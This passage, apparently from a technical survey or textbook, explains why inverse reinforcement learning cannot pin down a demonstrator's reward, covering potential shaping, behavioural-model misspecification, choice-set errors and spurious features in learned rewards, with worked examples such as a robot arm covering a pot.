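A new discount factor can have a similar effect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) considers demonstrators who choose better actions more often but not always. It proves that any reward compatible with such a demonstrator gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment's behaviour and the discount factor stay the same. If either changes, the developer needs the exact reward.

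Even in the same environment, a learned reward may not be an adequate replacement for the true reward. The two must have the same set of best policies, and it isn't enough for the demonstrator's policy to be among the best under the learned reward. The zero reward and the reward for the gripper's final position both fail because their sets of best policies differ from the true reward's.

### What each kind of data can settle

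*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward cannot be detected from different kinds of data. The results assume unlimited data, a finite environment, and a demonstrator or judge who behaves as the learning method assumes. The table summarises the main cases. An episode fragment is any part of an episode. In a noisy comparison, the judge sometimes picks the worse option, but less often when the difference is large.

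| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| The full policy of an optimal demonstrator who sometimes takes each optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Recordings of that demonstrator | The same, plus nearly any change in states the demonstrator never visits |
| Recordings of a demonstrator who makes random errors, costly ones less often | Potential shaping, redistribution between next states, and changes to unreachable steps |
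| The exact return of every possible episode | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at the start, and changes to unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and changes to unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of episode fragments | Changes to impossible steps only |
| Error-free comparisons of episode fragments | Rescaling, changes to impossible steps and, in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and the order of single-step rewards |

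The first row depends on the strong assumption that the demonstrator sometimes takes each of the optimal actions. Under a reward of zero, every action is optimal, so this demonstrator would sometimes throw the lid on the floor. Recordings in which that never happens rule out the zero reward, and they rule out the gripper-position reward for the same reason. A real operator probably has one habitual way of covering the pot and doesn't try equally good alternatives. Without the assumption, the recordings rule out neither reward.

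A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. In the left/right example, a perfect demonstrator always goes left, which shows that left is better but not by how much. A common model of an imperfect demonstrator makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return the demonstrator can expect after taking it and β measures how reliably they choose the better action. If β = 1 and the demonstrator goes left 73% of the time, the Q values of the two actions differ by about 1, since log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. If β is 0.5, they differ by about 2. The inferred difference therefore depends on the assumed β, and human errors may not follow this formula at all.

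Noisy comparisons are more informative about the reward than error-free ones for the same reason. Suppose each episode ends in one of three prizes, worth 0, 1 and x. Error-free comparisons can show that x is the best prize, but not whether it is worth 2 or 20. An agent choosing between a certain 1 and a 10% chance of x (otherwise 0) should take the certain prize if x is 2 and the gamble if x is 20.

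*Redistribution*, in the third row, arises when the result of an action is partly random. Suppose that letting go of the lid ends the episode, with the lid landing on the pot 80% of the time and on the floor 20% of the time. Letting go is worth 0.8 on average under a true reward of 1 for the pot and 0 for the floor, and also under a reward of 0 for the pot and 4 for the floor. A demonstrator would act the same way under both rewards, so they could not be told apart from any number of recordings.

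Skalse and colleagues conclude that in a fixed environment, most of these ambiguities don't matter to an agent that computes and follows an optimal policy. Of the data types in the table, only error-free comparisons are an exception, because of cases like the gamble. This is reassuring for developers, but it applies only to an agent that has already found the best policy. While the agent is still learning, it visits states that an optimal demonstrator never enters, where the learned reward can be almost anything. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, since practical algorithms often don't find the best one.

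The guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes. With a new gripper that always drops the lid, letting go has a true value of 0, but the reward that assigns 4 to the floor now gives it a value of 4. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's next-state probabilities differ between the two environments, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits the original data perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the next state. Restricting the reward to the current state, as AIRL does, rules out redistribution, but the true reward must then also depend only on the current state.

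Skalse and colleagues prove that a developer can also reduce the ambiguity by combining two kinds of data, if each resolves something the other leaves open. For example, knowing the long-run value of every action rules out potential shaping but not redistribution, while knowing the return of every episode rules out redistribution but not all shaping. They also find that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities in a single environment, so changing the environment may help more than adding another kind of data.

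### Demonstrations in several environments

If the demonstrator repeats the left/right task after the swap, they go right. No fixed pair of scores for the two actions can make left strictly better before the swap and right strictly better after it, but a reward for reaching the goal explains both recordings.

The general argument starts from a formula in Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. They study a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions varied, and λ is the weight of the bonus. The rewards compatible with the demonstrator's policy π are those of the form

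R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)]

where f is any function of the state and E[f(s′)] is its average over the states that can follow s and a. The first term comes from the demonstrations. The other two are potential shaping with Φ = −f, and the data say nothing about them. A maze with 49 cells and five actions has 245 rewards to learn, and f leaves one free number per cell, or 49 in total, however many demonstrations there are.

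A second environment changes E[f(s′)] because the same actions lead to different states. An incorrect reward can then fit the demonstrations from both environments only if its error looks like potential shaping in each. If the environments differ enough, the only such error is a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect behaviour when all episodes are equally long, so two nearly identical kitchens help very little. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) measures how much two environments differ by the angles between the sets of errors that cannot be detected in each. The smallest angle is always zero because both sets include the constant. The larger the second-smallest angle, the better the learned reward transfers to a new environment.

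These results assume that the demonstrator has the same goal in every environment and adapts fully to each one. A demonstrator who hasn't noticed the swap will go left out of habit, and a method that treats the move as deliberate will infer that they wanted the pit.

Demonstrations are expensive, so the developer's choice of environments also matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use the learning method to select the environments. In a warm-up phase, the method collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how strongly the best behaviour in each environment depends on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and collects the next demonstration where this dependence is strongest.

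After the warm-up, the guaranteed worst-case loss across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Having more environments available lengthens the warm-up but doesn't slow this rate. For an environment outside the available set, the guarantee includes an additional error from parts of the reward that matter there but that none of the available environments can reveal. More demonstrations do not reduce this error. For example, a developer who only changes the weight of the lid may learn nothing about how the operator would treat a pot of boiling water.

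Villin and colleagues tested this on small, randomly generated environments with 20 states and simulated demonstrators. Each method received 100 demonstrations, and methods that used several environments had ten available. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100 (lower is better). In the "even" sets, the training environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the "uneven" sets some were near-duplicates and others were very unusual.

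| Method | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the even sets, almost all of the improvement came from using several environments. Choosing them cleverly added little there, but mattered much more in the uneven sets. The last two rows show that when the demonstrations came from one environment, the learned reward did worse in new environments than copying the demonstrator. This weakens the case for preferring a learned reward because it is supposed to transfer.

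The method also chose environments that a person would probably not have thought of. In a set of 100 random mazes, it often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. With no goal to reach, the simulated demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that all the other cells had the same reward. In this set, active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking each maze in turn did with 100.

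The version without a warm-up did best in these tests, although the theory requires one. Villin and colleagues infer from this that their warm-up is longer than necessary. Their results so far cover small environments, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and demonstrators whose degree of randomness is given to the method. If the given value is wrong, the guarantees still hold, but with an additional error proportional to how far the demonstrator is from optimal.

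### Demonstrations after surprises

Outside a laboratory, a developer often cannot choose the environments. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that performs a series of tasks for the same person. Each task has its own known reward, such as one for parallel parking. The person also has an unknown reward θ that applies to every task, such as one for courtesy to other drivers. The agent should maximise the sum of the two. It proposes a policy for each task, and the person is "surprised" if the policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, as it might if the agent parked perfectly but boxed in the neighbouring cars. The person then demonstrates what they would have done.

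If the agent can design the tasks itself, it can find θ quickly. Amin and colleagues construct tasks in which the person can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state with a reward of zero. The agent adds a known bonus for staying. If the person stays, θ plus the bonus is at least zero, and if they leave, it is at most zero. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so for rewards between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine θ to within 0.01. Seven is enough for any number of states because the theory assumes that each demonstration shows what the person would do in every state, which is far more than a single recording shows.

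When the tasks simply arrive, the agent keeps a region of possible values for θ, shaped like a stretched ball, and acts as if the centre were correct. A surprise shows that the person's behaviour is better than the agent's under the true θ. This excludes everything on one side of a cut through the centre, and the agent then fits a new, smaller region around what remains. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of surprises is at most

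2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

where d is the number of unknown reward values. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065. The bound covers tasks chosen to be as awkward as possible, so ordinary use might produce far fewer surprises. But Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid a number of surprises that grows in proportion to d.

The agent may never learn θ under this scheme. If the same task keeps recurring, the agent can copy the first demonstration and never surprise the person again, even though many values of θ remain possible. This ambiguity is harmless until an unfamiliar task arrives. The person's reaction then gives the agent new information about θ.

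The scheme relies on the person to notice each mistake. Amin and colleagues suggest that if someone doesn't notice that a policy could be better, it arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable for matters of taste, but much less so for a lid that slid off after the operator looked away. In the version of the method that works with single recordings, the agent also acts before the person corrects it, so the surprises have real consequences. A thousand surprises might be acceptable when the agent is handling pot lids, but not when it is driving a car.

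### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Without further data, the developer has to pick one of the compatible rewards. Economists do this with a *normalising constraint*, an extra condition that only one of them satisfies. They may set the reward for doing nothing to zero, or require the rewards for all actions in a state to add up to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this by fixing the average reward in each state at a chosen value. In medicine, a developer could take this value from the recorded outcomes of standard care.

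A constraint of this kind recovers the true reward only if the true reward satisfies it. In the left/right example, requiring the two action rewards to add up to zero gives 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. This answer is unique, but it sends the agent into the pit after the swap. Belomestny and colleagues, who pick a reward by a least-squares rule, state that the rule selects a representative and does not remove the ambiguity.

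Some guarantees about transfer assume that the constraint is correct. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) considers demonstrations from one environment, such as a closed test track, and an agent that must act in another, such as city streets. If the reward is first estimated on the track and then used to plan in the city, any error in fitting the track data carries over into the city plan. Hao and colleagues solve both problems together, which cancels the leading part of that error, and their experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment agree with the theory. Their bounds on the agent's loss require that the constraint is correct, that the demonstrator follows the assumed model, and that the track data cover the situations that matter in the city. The method thus reduces the error in estimating the chosen reward but gives no evidence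 that the developer chose the right one.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that many existing methods arbitrarily pick one of the rewards compatible with the demonstrations. A cautious alternative is to choose the policy whose largest possible loss over all compatible rewards is smallest, but this can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli instead minimise the average loss, where the loss under a given reward is the best achievable return minus the policy's return. Because the policy does not affect the best achievable return, and its own return is linear in the reward, minimising the average loss amounts to planning with the average of the compatible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli derive formulas for this average under three common models of the demonstrator.

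An average also depends on how much weight each reward gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally makes some demonstrations more likely than others in advance, because some policies are optimal for a larger share of those rewards. They instead choose weights that make every policy the demonstrator might show equally likely beforehand.

Averaging the compatible rewards seems a sensible default when the developer knows nothing else, but it cannot add information that all of them lack. In the left/right example, left's score is at least as high as right's in every compatible scoring of the two actions. The same is true of the average, so the agent still walks into the pit after the swap. A single demonstration recorded after the swap would have shown that the demonstrator wanted the goal.

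## Assumptions about how the demonstrator behaves

If people tend to move towards what they want, a demonstrator who moves to the right after the swap wants the goal. The recording cannot confirm that assumption. Every method of inverse reinforcement learning assumes a rule, called the *behavioural model*, that connects what demonstrators want with what they do, and works backwards from their behaviour to find a reward. Even if the rule is correct, several rewards fit the same behaviour. With real people the rule is also wrong to some degree, because they misjudge distances, repeat bad habits and act on things that no camera recorded.

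### Three standard models

The simplest model is *optimality*, which assumes that the demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the operator of the robot arm once bumps the pot, a method that assumes optimality has to find a reward under which bumping the pot was the best available action.

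*Boltzmann rationality* is the previous section's model of an imperfect demonstrator, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). The demonstrator chooses at random when β, the *rationality parameter*, is 0, and approaches optimality as β grows. Between two actions, only the difference Δ in Q matters, and the demonstrator picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). When Δ = 1, this probability is 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5.

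Under *maximum causal entropy*, which AIRL uses, the demonstrator maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ + αH(sₜ)) ]

where H(sₜ) is the entropy of their action probabilities at step t, and α is the weight they give to keeping their behaviour varied. This looks much like Boltzmann rationality, but the demonstrator also values having options later. Suppose the operator can lower the lid directly for a reward of 1, or first move to a position from which ten different movements each earn 0.5. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational operator lowers the lid directly 62% of the time. With α = 1 and no discounting, an entropy-maximising operator does so only 14% of the time, because the ten alternatives add log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the value of the other route.

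*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that the Boltzmann model treats departures from the best choice as random noise rather than systematic bias. Suppose an operator tries to centre a lid but, because their camera is off-centre, puts it down a centimetre to the left in all 20 recordings. If the centre were the best position and the errors were random, the chance of 20 misses to the left would be less than one in a million. The learned reward will therefore favour putting the lid on the left.

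### Skill that varies from choice to choice

A demonstrator can usually choose the better option in every kind of choice and still mislead the learner about how much each choice matters. Suppose an operator is putting a lid on a pot by remote control. Lining the lid up rather than leaving it askew adds 1 to the true reward. Pressing gently rather than hard adds 2, because pressing hard may crack the pot. The operator sees the alignment clearly, so β = 2 for alignment, but can't feel the force through the remote control, so β = 0.5 for force. The learner assumes β = 1 for both and infers each difference in reward from the log odds of the operator's choices. It infers log(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2 for alignment and log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 for force, so it wrongly concludes that alignment matters more.

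| Choice | True difference | True β | Better option chosen | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lining up the lid | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2 |
| Pressing gently | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 1 |

The learner has reversed which choice matters more. An agent that can do both well will still do both, so the learned reward isn't misspecified in that setting. If a time limit later forces the agent to choose between them, it will line up the lid and press hard, losing 2 when it could have lost 1.

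A wrong β does much less harm when it is wrong by the same factor everywhere. If the operator's β were 2 for both choices, the learner would double both differences and keep their order. Villin and colleagues base their guarantees on the fact that a demonstrator whose β differs from the assumed one behaves exactly like one with the assumed β and a rescaled reward. The scale does matter if the developer adds another term to the learned reward, such as a penalty for using energy, because doubling the learned reward changes its weight relative to that term.

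The rescaling argument also holds only if there is enough data to estimate the choice probabilities and the fitted rewards can be any size. With few demonstrations, it can matter whether the assumed β is too high or too low. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested every pairing of true and assumed β in small grid worlds, using four values that ranged from random to optimal behaviour. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality appeared to work better than overestimating it. This makes sense because assuming a high β means treating every mistake as deliberate.

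Giving each kind of choice its own β would fix the example, but somebody has to find the values. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) simulates demonstrators who pursue some features and ignore others, with a separate β for each feature, and records how much each feature varies across their demonstrations. A developer can compare a real person's demonstrations with the simulated ones. If pressing force varies as much as it does for simulated demonstrators who ignore it, the person probably wasn't controlling it. The developer can't tell from the amount of variation whether the person didn't care about the force or had no way to feel it.

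### How much error each model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves which errors each of the three models can tolerate. The proofs assume the learner has unlimited data and so knows the demonstrator's action probabilities exactly. The learner then returns a reward that would produce those probabilities if its model were true. The table shows when this reward is guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true reward, and when it is guaranteed to rank all policies in the same order.

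| Assumed model | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Only if the model is exactly right | Never |
| Boltzmann rationality | If the optimal actions are the most frequent ones in every state, and every action has some chance | If only β is wrong, by the same factor everywhere |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | If only α is wrong, by the same factor everywhere |

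The middle column gives a lenient condition for the Boltzmann model. The operator with two levels of skill meets it by picking the better option more often in both cases. The learner then identifies the best policy correctly but ranks the other policies incorrectly, which is why the time limit causes trouble. The off-centre camera does not meet even that condition, because it makes the worse position more frequent than the better one.

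None of the models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong *dynamics*, the probabilities of what happens after each action. Both are easy to get wrong. Developers often pick γ somewhat arbitrarily, and estimates of how fast people discount future rewards vary widely. In 2023, Skalse and Abate still presumed that a nearly correct value would give a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that nothing guarantees this. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies, 1 means the opposite ranking, and about 0.5 means that the rankings are unrelated. However small the error in γ or in the dynamics, the learned reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one. (For γ, the only exception is an environment where actions make no difference.)

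This happens because potential shaping cancels only if the discount factor is the same throughout. Suppose the developer fits a reward with γ = 0.99, while the demonstrator and the later training use 0.98. The fitted reward may include the shaping term 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, because under the assumed model the term has no effect on the demonstrations. In training, all of the term cancels except (0.99 − 0.98)Φ(s′) at every step. If Φ is 1,000 whenever the gripper is raised, the agent earns 10 per step for holding the gripper up, which outweighs a reward of 1 for covering the pot.

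A wrong model of the dynamics has a similar effect. If the developer believes that a released lid lands on the pot 80% of the time and on the floor otherwise, then by the developer's calculation, adding −100 to the reward for the pot and +400 to the reward for the floor does not change the expected value of letting go. If the true figure is 81%, the same addition lowers that value by 5.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed action probabilities can be just as damaging, under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. If a demonstrator picks one of two nearly equal options 50.1% of the time, an error of 0.2 percentage points reverses the inferred preference. Fixing the overall size of the reward doesn't prevent this, since nearly all of that size may come from shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour.

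These are worst-case results. A single pair of rewards that the learner could confuse is enough to break the guarantee, even if most rewards cause no problem, and few learning methods would produce a reward with a bonus of 1,000 for a raised gripper. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the possible rewards can remove the bad cases. For example, if the true reward is given for only one particular step, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. A reward only for covering the pot comes close to this, but the developer must already know that nothing else matters.

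### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too begin with a bad case. They describe a reward by a list of numbers θ and measure the error as the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. They prove that when actions are continuous, for any data set and any assumed model of the demonstrator, there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model but causes a squared error more than half the largest possible.

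That demonstrator is very odd, however, because Hong and colleagues construct it by changing the action probabilities only at the exact actions in the recordings. The operator would have to be more likely than the model predicts to move 3.217 centimetres, but no more likely than it predicts to move 3.218.

To rule out such cases, they assume *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter has started to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

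average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how badly the assumed model predicts the demonstrator's actions under the true reward, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. A better behavioural model therefore brings a lower limit on the error.

Taken strictly, the condition requires every choice to be informative about every unknown part of the reward, which is more demanding than the chocolate example suggests. The operator with two levels of skill does not meet it, because how they line up the lid gives no information about how much they care about force. If both kinds of choice are equally common, the average divergence in the operator example is only about 0.07, but the squared error is 2.

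Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for two biases: wrong beliefs about the dynamics, and *myopia*, or discounting the future too heavily. Both bounds shrink in proportion to the bias, but their constants are very large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed γ of 0.99 and a true one of 0.98, the bound on the divergence is 500. The theory shows that the error vanishes as the bias does, but it gives little indication of how large the error will be in practice.

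Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators in three grid worlds. The demonstrators could head for a distant goal of unknown value or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some demonstrators underestimated that chance, and others were myopic. The error in the inferred goal value grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the demonstrators' actual behavior and the behavior the learner assumed. The same pattern appeared in a game of landing a spacecraft, where the learner inferred the position of the landing pad from demonstrators who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning the task.

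They then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumes these players are experts would tend to infer that the pad is closer to the middle than it is. When the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the imitated human policy, the error in the inferred pad position fell.

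This is encouraging for anyone who wants to improve a behavioural model, but every experiment had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. With one unknown, a learner can't get the relative importance of two things backwards, as it does in the lid example. Also, the best model in the human test was the imitated human policy, and a developer who already had a model of how people act under every possible reward would have solved most of the problem.

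The two sets of theorems are compatible because they assume different things. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which excludes the shaping terms behind Skalse and Abate's result on the discount factor. They average over data sets at the true reward, whereas Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward the learner considers possible. Hong and colleagues also measure error by distance in θ. Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be very close by that measure yet rank all policies in opposite orders, as a tiny reward and its negative do. For a reward with a few well-understood weights, Hong and colleagues' optimistic result is probably the better guide. A neural network that can represent almost any function of state and action is closer to the case that worries Skalse and Abate.

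### Separating goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a developer can't avoid assuming a fixed model of the demonstrator by learning their biases and goals from the same recordings, without making further assumptions. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), in which R is the reward and the *planner* p is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's biases. The observed policy is p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward.

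Consider an operator who reliably covers the pot. The following pairs all predict the recordings perfectly:

- The operator wants the pot covered and is good at getting what they want.
- The operator wants the pot uncovered and always picks the worst action for that purpose.
- The operator wants nothing and simply moves this way.
- The operator wants to make exactly these movements, and does.

Demonstrations in several environments resolve much of the ambiguity about the reward when the agent has a correct model of the demonstrator's behaviour, but they don't help when it can't assume one. A demonstrator who wants the opposite of what a competent one wants, and always fails to get it, will behave exactly like the competent one in every environment. If the agent can't exclude any reward, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward will be at least half the largest possible loss.

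When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The pairs in which the demonstrator wants nothing, or wants exactly these movements, add only a line or two to that program, so they are close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the goal and the competence adds two minus signs, so the pair with the opposite goal is about as simple as the sensible one.

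The remaining step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than these alternatives. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as a bias, and people even disagree with their own earlier answers.

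This step is the weakest part of the argument. It shows that a sensible account is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might contain real goals and real biases. A second objection is that the same reasoning would let a physicist replace the laws of nature with a bare list of everything that happens, yet nobody concludes that simplicity is useless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, replies that the choice between two physical theories with identical predictions doesn't matter in practice, whereas the choice between preferences matters a great deal because an agent will act on the reward. This reply seems right. The pair with the opposite goal also survives the first objection, since its near-equal simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture.

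Even knowing the demonstrator's internal workings might not be enough to identify its preferences. In a talk on the result, Armstrong described an agent whose whole algorithm is known, with boxes labeled as knowledge and preferences, and then erased the labels. Both boxes affect the choice of action, and swapping their labels would give an equally consistent description.

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably. Setting β to any positive value is such an assumption, because it means that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. This rules out an operator who always fails, which nobody would dispute for a pot lid. A developer can also measure the operator's mistakes on practice tasks with a known reward. In the lid example, this would reveal the two values of β, as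 long as the operator is equally good at the real task. Knowing the biases can even be an advantage. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which a learner that knew the type of a demonstrator's irrationality inferred the reward better than it could from an optimal demonstrator.

### Other options, another body

A learner can infer the wrong reward even from a demonstrator who chooses perfectly, if it is wrong about which options the demonstrator considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper bag with more peanuts on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two bags will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

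The *choice set* is the set of things the person could have done. The robot can detect an error in its assumed choice set, and fall back on a safe policy, only if the person does something outside that set. Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds, with unknown weights for touching lava and for each step taken. The table gives the *regret*, the return that the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right choice set, in three of the situations they tested (24 cases each).

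| Situation | Mean regret | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Each set has options the other lacks; both include the best one | 0.00 | 1.2 |
| The robot's set contains all the person's options and a better one | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Each set has options the other lacks; only the robot's includes the best one | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero throughout, so the wrong choice set usually did no harm. The very large losses came from cases where the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose the person has only two routes, both bad, and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's set leaves out the rejected route and includes several shorter routes with less lava, the robot infers that the person prefers long routes through lava, which is roughly the opposite of the true reward.

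Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set, which is more likely to include what the person rejected. That is reasonable protection against the worst case, but it doesn't help in the shopper's case, where the robot's set was already too large. In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that end at the goal, while the robot's set also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That one extra option led to a regret of 0.67.

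A difference between what the operator and the agent can physically do has the same effect. If the operator's joystick can't tilt the gripper, no recording will show a tilted lid. A learner that assumes the operator could have tilted it may infer that tilting is bad, and the agent will then avoid a movement that would have let steam escape safely. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans list the actions available to a person as the first of three things a learner can misunderstand, along with the person's information and long-term plans.

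With video recordings, the first problem is deciding what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who is attacked and hits back by reflex. Software that labels the blow as an action treats the reflex as evidence of what the pilot wants.

### Other information

If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans also mention a person who keeps forgetting passwords and so appears to enjoy resetting them. Inattention can look like a preference too. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could account for the behaviour of simulated drivers with limited attention by adding a reward for driving over patches of ice. A reward fitted this way may predict the drivers' behaviour well, but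 a car trained on it could steer towards ice.

The person can also know more than the record shows. A doctor sees that a patient looks pale, changes the treatment, and never writes down the reason. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a decision can look poor in the data even though it was nearly the best one possible at the time. The paper's method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation for the apparent mistake, and the developer has a reason to ask the doctor about it before fitting a reward to it.

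### Behaviour over longer periods

A demonstrator's behaviour can also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumes a fixed policy. An operator who makes 20 recordings is likely to be clumsier in the early ones, but a learner that uses a single β gives the early recordings as much weight as the later ones.

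Procrastination is harder to handle. Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and finishes it on the last. A rational person would write it on the first day or never, since waiting only adds a small penalty. After watching her relax for six days, a learner that assumes rationality with random noise is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finally writes it, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns almost to its starting estimate. A learner that allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which effort today counts for much more than the same effort tomorrow, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

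Long plans also make a bad behavioural model hard to notice. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal could reach 100%, but a small mistake about how the plan works might push it below 99%. A developer who chose by predictive accuracy would then pick the model with the wrong goal, and an agent trained on the reward from that model would carry on with the boring task after day 100.

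## Checking what the learned reward responds to

Predictive accuracy on data held back from training can also mislead a developer who fits a neural-network reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in three simulated tasks: a two-jointed arm reaching a target, a robot feeding a person with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a person's arm. They used each task's true reward to label the data and judge the results.

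To produce the data, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones. For each task, they recorded 324 attempts and used the true reward to mark the better one in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They fitted a small neural network as the learned reward, so that the better attempt in each pair tended to have the higher return, and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 new attempts. Finally, they trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

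| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned return of the agent trained on the learned reward | Learned return of the agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% | 45 | 3 |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% | 277 | 124 |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% | 17 | 10 |

The last two columns show that, in every task, the agent that failed more often had the higher learned return. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimised the learned reward successfully and was not the cause of the failures.

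### How spurious features get in

In the feeding task, the spurious feature was a relevant measurement in the wrong form. Let d be the distance in centimetres from the mouth forward to the spoon, negative when the spoon is behind the mouth. The true reward includes a penalty for |d|, while the learned reward in effect penalised d itself. At d = −10, the correct penalty is 10, but the learned reward gives a bonus of 10. The two formulas agree when the spoon is in front of the mouth, and most of the recorded attempts approached from there. The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

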